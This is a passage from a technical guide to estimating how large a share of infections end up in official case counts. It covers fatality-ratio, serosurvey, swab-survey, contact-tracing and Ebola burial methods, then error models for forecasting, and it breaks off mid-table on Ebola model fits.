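Dividing 329 deaths by 4,700 cases gives a delay-adjusted fatality ratio of 7%. Russell and colleagues assumed a true ratio of 1.4% among people with symptoms, and dividing that by 7% gives a reported share of 20%. An analyst who skipped the adjustment would divide 329 by all 15,000 cases, get a fatality ratio of 2.2% and conclude that the authorities were finding 64% of people with symptoms.

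Write f for the assumed fatality ratio, D for deaths to date and u for the number of reported cases with a known outcome. Then

reported share = f × u / D.

The estimated reported share is proportional to f, so an error in f causes an equal percentage error in the share. In the example, the reported share is 10% if the true ratio is 0.7% and 40% if it is 2.8%. Russell and colleagues let f vary from 1.2 to 1.5%, which would give 17 to 21%. They also cite an estimate of 1.7%, whose interval of 1.1 to 2.5% would give 16 to 36%.

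If f is wrong by the same factor every week, the estimated level of ρ is wrong but its trend is right. A change in f is more harmful, because it looks like a change in reporting. Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios*, estimated that the share of infected people who died in England fell from 0.67% in 2020 to 0.097% in late 2021 and early 2022, as vaccination spread and the Omicron variant took over. They estimated ρ in the later period at 33.8%. An analyst who still used the fatality ratio from 2020 would have got more than 230%. That is impossible, but the error from a smaller change in f could go unnoticed.

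The result also has to be converted to ρ, the share of all infections that are reported, because Russell and colleagues estimated the share of symptomatic people who become reported cases. They assumed that half of infections cause no symptoms, with a range of 10 to 70%. If only people with symptoms get reported, the 20% in the example becomes a ρ of 10%, with a range of 6 to 18% from uncertainty about the asymptomatic share alone. Starting from an infection fatality ratio avoids the conversion, but that ratio is hard to estimate early in an epidemic.

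Missing deaths make reporting look better than it is. For April 2020, the method gave Belarus a reported share of 100%, the highest in Europe. This estimate probably reflects missing deaths, since Belarus is one of the countries where Kobak found more than ten excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death. A young population can have the same effect, because it has fewer deaths for the same number of infections, and Russell and colleagues used one fatality ratio for all countries in their main results.

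Repeating the calculation for each day and fitting a smooth curve through the results showed that, in many countries, the reported share fell as the first wave grew and recovered afterwards. Reported cases therefore rose more slowly than infections, and later fell more slowly too. In China and the United States in early 2020, by contrast, expanding testing exaggerated growth. Case counts can overstate or understate early growth, depending on whether testing is growing faster or more slowly than the epidemic.

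In a comparison of 12 countries, correcting for the changing share also moved the date of the peak by 21 days in the United States, 18 in India, four in Russia, three in Chile and one in Spain. The date did not change in the other seven, although two of those, Brazil and Mexico, might not have peaked yet. The published comparison does not give the direction of the shifts. The heights of the peaks changed much more. France reported 7,578 new cases at its peak, while the corrected figure was about 135,000 people with symptoms.

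Russell and colleagues compared their estimates with antibody surveys, and every survey except Denmark's fell within their 95% intervals. This is some reassurance about the general level of the estimates. But the intervals were wide, partly because the assumed share of infections without symptoms ranged from 10 to 70%, so the comparison could not have revealed a moderate error.

### Antibody surveys

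An antibody survey estimates how many people have ever had the infection, including those who never felt ill. Two surveys are needed to estimate ρ for the period between them. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* gives the formula:

ρ = new reported cases / (population × rise in the share with antibodies).

Suppose the share of people with antibodies in a city of one million rises from 4% to 7% between two surveys, while the cumulative count rises from 4,000 to 13,000 cases. There were 30,000 new infections and 9,000 new reported cases, so the reporting rate ρ was 30% between the surveys. Dividing all 13,000 cases by all 70,000 infections gives 19%, because these totals include the early months when reporting was worse. Many published ratios are cumulative and therefore react slowly to a change in ρ.

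Antibodies take about two weeks to appear and can later fade below the level a test can detect. If a tenth of the people who were positive in the first survey had become negative by the second, the measured rise would be 26,000 people and the estimate of ρ would be 35%. The same study calculated changing rates only until January 2021 and then held ρ constant, partly for this reason.

Even a large antibody survey gives an imprecise estimate of ρ when few people have been infected. *A longitudinal study of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence in a random sample* describes a 2020 survey in Hiroshima that found one positive result among 3,025 people. Scaled up to the prefecture, this result gave an estimate of 922 infections, with a 95% interval of 0 to 2,730. The authorities had reported 458 cases, so ρ could have been between 17% and 100%. One additional false positive would have doubled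 the estimate of infections.

Surveys also show that ρ can differ widely between countries, so an analyst should be wary of borrowing it from another country. *U.S. CDC support to international SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence surveys, May 2020–February 2022* lists five African surveys with ratios from 21 infections per reported case in Addis Ababa (ρ = 4.8%) to 295 in Senegal (ρ = 0.3%). Within one place, the ratio often fell over time. *Seroprevalence trends of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in the adult population* reports at least 8.9 infections per case in São Paulo in June 2020 and 4.3 in January 2021. *SARS-CoV-2 Sero-Surveillance in Greece* also reports a gradual decline and attributes it mainly to increased testing.

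### Swabs from a random sample

Testing a random sample for the virus itself gives a more current estimate. England's REACT-1 study invited people at random from the national register of patients and tested between 95,000 and 175,000 of them in each of 19 rounds, roughly monthly, from May 2020 to March 2022. Eales and colleagues compared the results with daily case counts and got these reporting rates:

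| Period | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| May to early December 2020 | 28.3% | 27.5 to 29.2% |
| End of December 2020 to mid-July 2021 | 57.6% | 56.0 to 59.4% |
| September 2021 to March 2022 | 33.8% | 33.3 to 34.3% |

Within the first period, ρ rose from about 20% to about 30% when England opened testing to the wider community in July 2020. Within the last period, ρ dropped sharply from December 2021 to March 2022, during the Omicron waves, when infections were very common and home tests ran short.

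A swab survey measures how many people test positive, not how many became infected that day. Eales and colleagues assumed that people test positive for 14 days on average and that a swab detects 79% of infections. If 1% of a population of one million tests positive, about 12,700 people are infected, and about 900 become infected each day. With 270 reported cases a day, ρ is 30%. If people test positive for only 10 days, there are about 1,270 new infections a day and ρ is 21%. As with the fatality ratio, a constant error affects the level of ρ but not its trend. People who keep testing positive long after infection also bias the estimate, mainly just after a large wave ends.

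The intervals in the table don't include these uncertainties and are too narrow as a guide to the true ρ. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* pools nine estimates from a second English survey, by the Office for National Statistics, for September to November 2020 and gets 38.7% (36.1 to 41.4%), while Eales and colleagues have about 30% for the same months. Both surveys tested tens of thousands of people or more, so the difference more likely comes from how the researchers converted positive swabs into infections than from sampling error. The Dutch study then applied the English figure to the Netherlands by assuming that the two countries had similar testing policies and a similar willingness to get tested, which it calls a strong assumption.

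Random surveys usually start too late to measure the reporting rate in the first weeks of an epidemic. Results from the pilot of the Office for National Statistics survey begin on 27 April 2020, about two weeks after reported cases peaked in the UK. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* works backwards from this survey. It estimates how many cases the later, wider testing would have found in March and April, uses the later detection rate to convert those cases to infections, and compares the infections with the cases that authorities reported. The early estimates of ρ therefore depend on a hypothetical case count.

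### Test positivity and wastewater

Test positivity requires no extra data collection, because laboratories already count their tests. If a case count rises only because of extra testing, the share of positive tests should fall. *Ethnic and socioeconomic differences in SARS-CoV-2 infection* uses the same reasoning to check whether some groups had more confirmed infections only because they had more tests.

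Positivity has its own bias, as the earlier example of new testing sites shows. In that example, infections rose by 20% and reported cases rose from 100 to 180. If tests doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, positivity fell from 10% to 9%. Reported cases therefore overstate the growth in infections, while positivity falls even though infections rose, partly because the extra tests go to people who are less likely to be infected.

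Low positivity is also weak evidence that ρ is high. Russell and colleagues compared their estimates with the number of tests per new case, which is the inverse of positivity, and found a correlation of only 0.16. During two weeks in March 2020, the UK did 80 tests per new case, compared with a European average of 27, yet the researchers estimate that it was detecting only 3 to 10% of people with symptoms. A country can have low positivity and still miss most cases if it repeatedly tests the same narrow group of people.

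The amount of virus in wastewater doesn't depend on whether people seek tests, since infected people shed virus whether or not they feel ill. The amount per infection varies with the variant, the stage of illness and the sewer system, so researchers can rarely estimate the number of infections from a concentration without a survey to calibrate it. Concentrations are more useful for tracking the trend in infections. If shedding per infection stays constant, the growth rate of reported cases minus the growth rate of virus in sewage equals the growth rate of the reporting rate, ρ. Rain that dilutes the samples, or a new variant that changes shedding, will look like a change in reporting.

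### Known infectors and known contacts

For diseases that spread through close contact, such as Ebola, investigators try to find out who infected each patient. *Measuring the unknown* (Jarvis, Gimma and colleagues, 2022) uses their findings to estimate ρ. For cases with a single likely infector, the estimate is the share of those infectors who are in the official count. If investigators identify the infector in 200 cases and 120 of those infectors are in the official count, the estimate of ρ is 60%, plus or minus about seven percentage points.

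Jarvis and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 simulated outbreaks in each of 12 settings. It had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in 89 to 96% of outbreaks, depending on the setting. In outbreaks with fewer than 100 reported cases, about half of the estimates were within five percentage points of the truth. The researchers recommend at least 100 successful investigations, which limits the method's use in the first weeks and makes weekly estimates impossible in most outbreaks.

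The simulations assumed that investigators always knew whether an infector was in the count and that reported and unreported patients infected equally many people. The estimate is too low if investigators miss real links, or if unreported patients infect more people than reported patients do, for instance at funerals. An area with no surveillance makes the estimate too high, because it contributes no investigated cases and its missed infections never enter the calculation.

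Health authorities more often publish the share of new cases who were already on a list of contacts. This condition is harder to meet because the infector must be a reported case who named the person, and tracers must have added that person to the list. If ρ is 60% and tracers list half of the contacts who later fall ill, the share will be around 30%. But tracers will notice more illnesses among the people on their list because they are watching them, which pushes the share up. The share is best read as an indicator of whether surveillance is improving.

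The share ranges from 6% for Ebola in Sierra Leone to 31% for Ebola in Guinea and 99% for SARS in Canada, according to *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases*. WPLG's *Majority of new Ebola cases in eastern Congo are from unknown chains* (2026) reports a July announcement by the World Health Organization (WHO) that 80% of new cases in the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 came from unknown chains of transmission. By late September, tracers had identified about 30,000 contacts but would have expected more than 400,000, according to The Straits Times' *Congo Ebola contact tracing falls far short as outbreak spreads* (2026). These figures suggest that ρ was low, but much of the gap could come from unlisted contacts of reported cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives a follow-up rate of 79 to 84% for the eight weeks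 to early December. That rate covers only people already on the lists, so it can be high while most chains remain unknown.

### Ebola burials in Sierra Leone

During the West African Ebola epidemic, Sierra Leone required a special burial team for every death outside hospital, whatever the suspected cause. The teams were supposed to swab each body. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* (Dalziel, Lau and colleagues, 2018) uses the swabs to estimate ρ for each week in four districts. The data cover 6,491 burials from October 2014 to early April 2015. The teams had test results for 4,020 of these burials, and 386 were positive.

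The method estimates how many Ebola deaths the teams did not detect. Dalziel and colleagues took a rate of 8.2 deaths at home per 1,000 people a year from a household survey in the capital. That is about 158 deaths a week in a district of one million people. Suppose the teams test 60 bodies in a week and six are positive. If Ebola was equally common among the other 98 deaths, about ten of those people also died of it without being reported. Dividing these ten deaths by the share of unreported patients who die gives the number of unreported cases. If that share is 50%, there are about 20 unreported cases, and with 30 reported ones ρ is 60%. Dalziel and colleagues used 50% for their central estimates and 25% and 90% as extremes, which would give a ρ of 43% and 73% in this example.

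They found large differences between districts on the same date, 20 October 2014:

| District | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|
| Western Area Urban (the capital) | 68% |
| Western Area Rural | 55% |
| Bo | 33% |
| Bombali | 27% |

By 5 January 2015 the estimated reporting rate for the capital had reached 96%, while the estimates for Bo and Bombali were still close to their starting values. By the end of March the estimates were at least about 83% in all four districts. Earlier studies, which each assumed one constant rate, estimated ρ at between 33 and 83%. Differences in the rate between places and months could explain part of that disagreement.

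In Bombali, the reporting rate ρ rose mostly in the last 12 weeks, which would have added about 0.09 a week to the growth rate of reported cases, so an epidemic shrinking by 0.20 a week would have appeared to shrink by only 0.11. Correcting for ρ changed transmission estimates little around the capital but substantially in Bo and Bombali, particularly early on.

The death rate from the capital may not hold elsewhere, but Dalziel and colleagues argue that the error would have to be unrealistically large to explain a reporting rate that more than doubled. The exact percentages are less certain because the share of unreported patients who die is a guess with a very wide range. The method also needs burial teams that swab people whom nobody suspected of having Ebola, and few places have such teams at the start of an outbreak. Deaths outside treatment centres are also common in the current outbreak.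 WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) counts 335 among the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and early November.

### The latest weeks

To allow for late reports, analysts usually divide each of the newest counts by the share of reports that has normally arrived by that stage. Here is an epidemic with a constant 200 cases a week:

| Week | Reports so far | Share that has usually arrived | Corrected count |
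|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Two weeks ago | 190 | 95% | 200 |
| Last week | 130 | 65% | 200 |
| This week | 30 | 15% | 200 |

The raw counts appear to show a collapse in cases, although nothing has changed. The correction gives the number of cases that authorities will eventually report, which the analyst must still divide by ρ to get the number of infections. The correction also magnifies noise. If 35 reports had arrived this week instead of 30, the corrected count would be 233.

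Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, tested several corrections for reporting delays on dengue in Puerto Rico and influenza-like illness in the United States. Only about 5% of dengue reports arrived in the first week, while 70 to 90% of influenza reports arrived immediately. Without any correction, 95% prediction intervals contained 2 to 60% of the eventual national counts, depending on the disease, the model and how far ahead the forecast was made.

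Every correction for past delays improved coverage in these data, with similar or smaller errors. For dengue, dividing each recent count by the share of cases usually reported by then raised coverage to about 65%. When the researchers drew many plausible final counts for each recent week and forecast from all of them, coverage came close to 90%. Forecasting from a single corrected count ignores the uncertainty about missing reports, which makes the intervals too narrow.

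These corrections depend on reporting delays staying similar to those in past seasons. In simulations where reporting had become much faster, correcting with the old pattern inflated the counts, produced huge errors and left coverage at 10 to 60%. Where reporting had become slower, the old pattern corrected too little but still did better than no correction. Beesley and colleagues conclude that underestimating the shortfall is safer than severely overestimating it. Estimating delays from only the most recent weeks restored coverage to about 95% for forecasts one week ahead. Beesley and colleagues also suggest dropping the latest weeks when the delays are unknown and the first reports contain less than half of the final count. If the first reports are more complete than that, dropping them usually does more harm than good by discarding information.

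A 2017 diphtheria outbreak among Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh shows how a forecast can overshoot when delays shorten. Médecins Sans Frontières asked modellers how many hospital beds it would need. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* (Finger, Funk and colleagues, 2019) gives the forecasts from the final version of the modellers' model. Using the data available on 12 December, it predicted that cases in the Balukhali camp would peak on 19 December, with 303 that day (95% interval 122 to 599). The epidemic had already peaked on 10 December, with 94 cases in Balukhali, and on 19 December the camp had 54, far below the interval.

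Early patients took as long as 13 days on average to come to the clinic, but by early December the typical delay was two days. The correction used all past patients, including the slow ones, so it added too many missing cases to the newest counts. If a clinic has already seen 40% of a day's patients but the old pattern implies 20%, the corrected count is twice the true one.

The delays were part of the problem, but Finger and colleagues had also assumed that about 10% of infections became reported cases, with little room for other values. When they later removed this assumption, the model correctly placed the peak in the past, but mainly because of one recent data point that nobody could have trusted at the time. From 18 December they estimated delays from recent patients only. The forecast of 20 December was for 912 cases by the end of the year (367 to 2,183), and the actual number was 616.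 The next forecast, on 26 December, was for 270, and the actual number was 252.

### A range for each period

The product of this work is a central value and a range of ρ for each period. The periods should follow the dated list of changes in testing and case definitions, since an average across such a change describes neither side of it. For a 12-week outbreak the result might look like this:

| Weeks | Central ρ | Range | Evidence |
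|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5% | 1 to 15% | A handful of deaths |
| 4–6 | 10% | 6 to 16% | Deaths |
| 7–9 | 20% | 15 to 27% | Deaths and an antibody survey |
| 10–12 | 25% | 12 to 45% | Few deaths so far, late reports |

The range for the reporting rate is often widest, relative to its central value, at the start, when there are few deaths and no surveys. It widens again in the last weeks, because most of the deaths from recent infections have not happened yet, and forecasters depend most on those weeks.

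When sources disagree about the reporting rate, the range should span their estimates. For England in autumn 2020, that range is roughly 28 to 41%, although neither survey's own interval is much more than five percentage points wide.

The analyst should also record which errors affect all the periods. In the table, ρ doubles between weeks 4–6 and weeks 7–9, which adds about 0.23 a week to the growth rate of reported cases. If the assumed fatality ratio is too high by the same factor throughout, every value of ρ is too high, but the 0.23 correction is still right. If the error affects only one of the two periods, the correction is wrong too.

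## Turning reporting error into error bars: the choice of model

To turn a range of reporting rates for each period into an error band, the analyst also has to decide how far a single week's count may differ from its expected value and whether errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated. These decisions make up the error model, the part of a model that describes how reported counts arise from infections.

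The table lists six common choices. As before, I stands for infections, C for reported cases and ρ for the reporting rate. The expected number of reported cases is μ = ρI.

| Error model | Formula | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | I = C/ρ | ρ is known | Large counts and a steady, well-measured ρ |
| Binomial reporting | variance of C = ρ(1 − ρ)I | Each infection has the same independent chance of entering the count | Small counts from one stable reporting system |
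| Overdispersed counts | variance of C = μ + μ²/k | Scatter stays large relative to the count, however many cases there are | Most routine series with enough past data to estimate k |
| Variance set by hand | for example, C²/4 | The forecaster can judge the size of the errors | Ensemble filters, if past outbreaks are available for testing the setting |
| Varying reporting rate | ln ρₜ = ln ρₜ₋₁ + random step | ρ changes gradually | Testing is changing and outside data on ρ exist |
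| Bounds | C/ρ(high) ≤ I ≤ C/ρ(low) | ρ lies within the limits | Nobody can defend probabilities for ρ |

Analysts often combine these, for instance by using binomial reporting with a rate that varies.

A fixed multiplier corrects only the level of the count, and it can hide how little data there is. With a reporting rate ρ of 5%, 10 reported cases become 200 infections. A model with Poisson scatter fitted to the 200 has a standard deviation of 14, or 7%. But the 200 comes from only 10 reports, whose own scatter is about 31%. It is safer to fit the reported counts and put ρ inside the model.

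### Why binomial scatter is not enough

Suppose there are 10,000 infections and each has a 10% chance of being reported. Under a binomial model, the expected count is 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 30. An analyst who sees 1,000 cases and assumes the 10% is correct would estimate roughly 9,400 to 10,600 infections. If the reporting probability ρ could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the same count is consistent with 5,000 to 20,000 infections.

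On a logarithmic scale the two sources of error add up simply:

variance of ln I ≈ (1 − ρ)/C + variance of ln ρ.

If 5 to 20% is a 95% range centred on 10%, the standard deviation of ln ρ is about 0.354. Binomial scatter adds 0.030, which raises the combined standard deviation only to 0.355. The band would therefore hardly change without the scatter, but it would be about twelve times too narrow if it included only the scatter and ignored the uncertainty about ρ. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because 100,000 reported cases would shrink the scatter to 0.003 but leave the uncertainty about ρ as large as before. Scatter matters mainly in the first days, since with 10 reported cases it is about 0.30, nearly as large as the uncertainty about ρ.

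The binomial formula also requires cases to enter the count independently. Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, use binomial reporting but warn that certain doctors or hospitals may systematically fail to report. In an extreme version, 100 clinics each see 100 of the 10,000 infections, and each clinic has a 10% chance of reporting all its patients and otherwise reports none. The expected count is still 1,000, but its standard deviation is 300 instead of 30.

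Overdispersed models allow for this kind of clustering. The usual one is the negative binomial distribution, with variance μ + μ²/k. A small k means a lot of extra scatter, and a very large k brings back the Poisson distribution. Here is the standard deviation as a percentage of the expected count:

| Expected count | Poisson | k = 100 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |
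| 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 32% |

Relative scatter never falls below 1/√k, so large counts no longer look almost exact. An analyst can estimate k from how much past counts scatter around a smooth curve, if nobody has already smoothed those counts. But this estimate cannot include a constant error in ρ, because missing the same 90% of infections every week adds no scatter.

Setting k at about 8 gives each large count an error of 35%, the same as the uncertainty in ρ. This makes each week's error bar a reasonable width, but the model still treats the errors in different weeks as independent, which is rarely true of errors in ρ.

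### Variances set by hand

Many forecasters use an ensemble filter, a method that weather forecasters also use. The filter runs a few hundred simulated epidemics side by side, each with its own infections and transmission rate. When a new count arrives, the filter moves the simulations towards it. The size of the move depends on the spread of the simulations and on a number called the observation error variance, which expresses how far the count may be wrong:

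share of the gap closed = simulation variance / (simulation variance + error variance).

Suppose the simulations average 800 cases with a standard deviation of 200, and the authorities report 1,000. The next table compares three rules for the error variance. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* uses a fiftieth of the squared count, with a minimum of 10, and *SARS-CoV-2 transmission dynamics in Mozambique and Zimbabwe* uses a quarter of the squared count, with a minimum of 4.

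| Error variance | Standard deviation of the count's error | Simulations' new average | Their new standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (Poisson) | 32 | 995 | 31 |
| C²/50 | 141 | 933 | 115 |
| C²/4 | 500 | 828 | 186 |

With the Poisson variance, the filter gives almost no weight to its own simulations and almost all of it to one count, whereas with C²/4 the count barely changes the filter's estimate. Neither is right in general, because the appropriate weight depends on how bad the reporting is.

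The error variance is usually chosen by judgement. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* describes it as "often set heuristically due to a lack of data". That study set the variance at a baseline plus a multiple of the average influenza level over the previous three weeks, and tried 18 combinations. For an average of 1,000, these imply standard deviations from about 100 to 265. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* cites an influenza rule from Shaman and colleagues that sets the variance at 100,000 plus a fifth of the squared average of the previous three weeks. The 100,000 suits the scale of the influenza index they were forecasting, but in an outbreak with 50 cases a week it would give a standard deviation of more than 300 cases.

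Both influenza studies could test their settings on past seasons. A new epidemic has no past seasons, so a forecaster should at least run the filter with several variances and show how much the results differ. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* instead derives the filter's error variance from an overdispersed count model. The forecaster then has to justify a value of k, which is easier to compare with data than a variance set directly.

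A second setting affects the width of the forecast. Each update narrows the spread of the simulations, and after many updates the spread can become so small that the filter gives new counts no weight. To prevent this, the Mozambique and Zimbabwe study widens the spread slightly before every update. The final band therefore depends on the forecaster's choices as well as the data.

### A reporting rate that varies

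When ρ is changing, the analyst can let it move a little each week:

ln ρₜ = ln ρₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is a random step with standard deviation τ. The choice of τ limits how fast ρ can change. With τ = 0.1, ρ will usually stay within a factor of 1.5 of its starting value over four weeks. If the estimates for the United States in early March 2020 are right, ρ was then rising by about 0.74 a week, more than seven times that τ. A model with small steps would have mistaken most of that rise for growth in infections. Setting τ high enough to allow it would make every other week very uncertain. It is better to keep τ small and add a separate jump on each date when the testing rules or the case definition changed.

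Spannaus and colleagues let ρ vary in this way for New York and Tennessee. They fitted two standard transmission models to weekly counts from March to August 2020, once with a constant ρ and once with a varying one. They then predicted the week beginning 31 August. The varying ρ gave narrower prediction intervals and average predictions closer to the outcome in three of the four comparisons. They saw no clear improvement in the fourth, which used one of the New York models.

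The more flexible model gives narrower predictions, probably because a varying ρ can absorb some of the irregularities in the counts, which leaves less uncertainty for the coming week. In a model with constant ρ, every irregularity has to come from a change in transmission or from random scatter, and both widen the forecast.

All the 75% intervals, wide and narrow, contained the reported numbers, but two outcomes, one for each state, are far too few to show whether the narrower intervals were calibrated. Tennessee also changed its definition of an active case on 3 September, during the predicted week. The researchers give this as the reason for the wide Tennessee intervals, but a change in September cannot have widened a forecast made from data up to 30 August.

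Good predictions of reported cases also don't show that the estimated ρ is right. For New York from 1 March to 24 May, the model with varying ρ estimated 530,411 infections from 383,560 reported cases, with a 95% interval of 403,285 to 900,077 infections. That makes ρ about 72%, or 43% at the upper end of the interval. The state-by-state estimates from other data for the same spring were all below 40%. The published equation for ρ also includes an upward drift, so the rise in reporting that Spannaus and colleagues found may come partly from the model.

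### Bounds without probabilities

When nobody can defend any probabilities for ρ, the analyst can set limits on it and calculate the lowest and highest number of infections those limits allow, without claiming that the middle of that range is more likely than the ends. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari took this approach to COVID-19 in 2021.

Suppose a city of one million people tests 20,000 of them, and 2,000 are positive. If the tests are accurate, at least 2,000 people are infected. The upper limit requires an assumption about the untested people. A mild one is that they are no more likely to be infected than those tested, since tests mostly go to people with symptoms or known contacts. At most 10% of the city, or 100,000 people, is then infected, and the reporting rate ρ lies between 2% and 100%.

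This range is wide because the assumption is weak. A random swab survey would narrow it far more than a cleverer formula would. We can also infer little about the trend from bounds on single weeks. If ρ could be anywhere from 5 to 20% in each of two weeks and the count stays the same, infections may have quadrupled or fallen by three quarters. To narrow the range of possible trends, the analyst has to add a limit on how fast ρ can change. Bounds are useful to a planner who must prepare for the worst case, but they can't provide a forecast with a stated 95% coverage because they contain no probabilities.

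### Drawing the band

An analyst who draws an error band around early counts has to choose the band's scale and centre, and how the errors are related from week to week.

Reporting error should normally be modelled on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 reported cases and ρ between 5% and 20%, the band runs from 5,000 to 20,000 infections around a central value of 10,000. Each end is a factor of two from the centre, so the band is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a band symmetric around 10,000 that reaches 20,000 also reaches zero. The hand-set variance of C²/4 has a similar problem if the filter treats the errors as normally distributed. The 95% error bar for 1,000 cases then runs from 20 to 1,980, which allows the count to be fifty times too high but only about half what it should be. Under-reported counts need an error bar that allows for a larger factor of error when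 the count is too low than when it is too high.

Logarithms cannot handle a week with no cases, which is common early on, and they put the mean above the median. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.354, the mean is 6% above the median; at a standard deviation of 1, it is 65% above. The analyst should state whether the central line shows the mean or the median. *Towards Improved Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo* (Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) uses square roots instead, with a standard deviation of 1. This allows zeros and gives a count of 1,000 a standard deviation of about 63. It works for scatter but poorly for doubt about ρ, because the relative error shrinks as counts grow, as it does with the Poisson formula.

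Where to centre the band depends on what it represents. If 100 reported cases probably mean about 1,000 infections, a band for infections should be centred around 1,000. A band from 50 to 200, centred on the reported count, excludes the likely number, and its lower half implies fewer infections than reports, which would require many duplicate reports or false positives. A band for next month's reported cases should be centred around the reported counts, but it should cover only scatter, duplicates and late reports.

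Correcting only the early weeks is a serious mistake. Suppose reported cases rise from 100 in week 1 to 2,000 in week 6, while ρ rises from 10% to 25%:

| What the analyst corrects | Week 1 | Week 6 | Growth rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2,000 | 0.60 |
| Both weeks | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.42 |
| Only week 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.14 |

The last row compares infections in week 1 with reported cases in week 6, and the epidemic seems to have almost stopped growing.

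Whether reporting errors are correlated from week to week matters as much as the width of the band, but a chart of the band doesn't show it. Suppose we fit a straight line to the logarithms of six weeks of corrected counts, with ρ somewhere between 5% and 20% in each week. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The standard error of the average log level falls from 0.354 for a single week to 0.145, and the growth rate has a 95% margin of about ±0.17 a week. If ρ is unknown but the same in all six weeks, the level remains as uncertain as in a single week, but the growth rate has no error from this source.

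If ρ instead climbs steadily from 5% to 20% over the six weeks, the estimated growth rate is too high by 0.28 a week. This is well outside the ±0.17 that independent errors would allow, even though every week's ρ was inside the band. Treating the errors as independent therefore understates the uncertainty in the level. It also adds spurious uncertainty to the trend when ρ is constant and allows too little when ρ drifts.

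A better error model includes all three patterns. The errors in weeks s and t then have covariance

a² + τ² × min(s, t), plus b² if s = t.

Here a is the shared uncertainty about the level of ρ, τ is the size of its weekly steps, and b is the independent scatter. A simulation draws one starting value and one path of ρ for each epidemic, instead of a new ρ every week. The range of ρ for the whole period determines a, and the list of testing changes helps to set τ.

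Published models often keep only the b² term. *Transmission matrix parameter estimation of COVID-19 evolution with age compartments*, for example, treats observation errors as independent, although it lists limited testing and delayed reports among them, and both usually last for weeks.

### When a constant reporting rate still causes bias

A constant ρ doesn't affect the growth rate of reported cases, but it can bias models that use other features of the data. Bracher and Held studied one such model for diseases that circulate for years. It predicts each week's infections from imported infections and the infections of earlier weeks. It uses how closely each week's count follows the previous ones to estimate how many people each infected person infects.

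Random under-reporting weakens this link, because a low count may only mean that fewer people got tested that week. Bracher and Held simulated 1,000 series of eight years each, with an average of 50 infections a week and 0.57 new infections caused by each infected person. They then kept 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the infections at random and analysed the remaining counts in three ways:

- When they used the correct ρ in a method designed for under-reported counts, the estimates were right on average, but they varied more as ρ fell.
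- When they ignored under-reporting, the estimates were biased, and badly so at low ρ.
- When they multiplied the counts by 1/ρ before fitting, they got the right number of imported infections, but the other estimates were still biased.

By their formulas, at ρ = 10% the correlation between one week's count and the next falls from 0.47 to 0.22. An analyst who ignored under-reporting would estimate about 0.39 new infections per infected person instead of 0.57, and an average interval between infections of 2.0 weeks instead of 1.4. Multiplying every count by ten gives the same two wrong estimates, because it scales the noise along with the signal and leaves the correlation at 0.22.

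The effect was smaller in real data. For rotavirus in Berlin, Bracher and Held assumed a reporting probability ρ of 4.3% and estimated between 0.72 and 1.02 new infections per infected person, depending on the season. Assuming full reporting gave 0.56 to 1.00, with most of the change in the low season. Letting ρ rise from 4.3% to 6.3% during 2005 made little difference.

These results matter less for a fast-growing outbreak. Bracher and Held found weaker biases when counts were high, and suggest that the biases may be negligible with hundreds or thousands of cases. They also expect little benefit from modelling under-reporting if the only goal is to predict future counts. That advice is sound when ρ is stable, as it was in all their simulations, but it doesn't extend to the first weeks of an epidemic, when ρ can change quickly.

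### Can case counts reveal the reporting rate?

Researchers disagree about whether a model can estimate ρ from case counts alone. During early exponential growth it cannot. If infections grow as I₀e^(rt), reported cases grow as

Cₜ = ρI₀e^(rt).

The counts determine r and the product ρI₀, but not ρ. Fifty reported cases in the first week could mean 1,000 infections at ρ = 5% or 100 at ρ = 50%, and both give the same curve of reported cases from then on.

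The curves separate once enough people have been infected to slow transmission. Suppose transmission in a city of one million has slowed by 20% because a fifth of the residents have been infected and are now immune. If the authorities have recorded 20,000 cases out of those 200,000 infections, ρ is 10%. But transmission also slows when people stay at home. If half the slowdown came from changed behaviour, the same case counts would mean that only 100,000 people were infected and ρ is 20%.

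The West African Ebola epidemic shows how this can mislead. Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, multiplied the size of their modelled epidemic by a factor k, unrelated to the k of the negative binomial, which combines the reporting rate with the share of the population at risk. They fitted the model to cumulative cases and deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together, adding a month of data at a time:

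| Data up to | Estimated k |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2014 | 0.26 |
| 1 August 2014 | 0.31 |
| 1 September 2014 | 0.38 |
| 1 October 2014 | 0.0018 |
| 1 November 2014 | 0.0018 |

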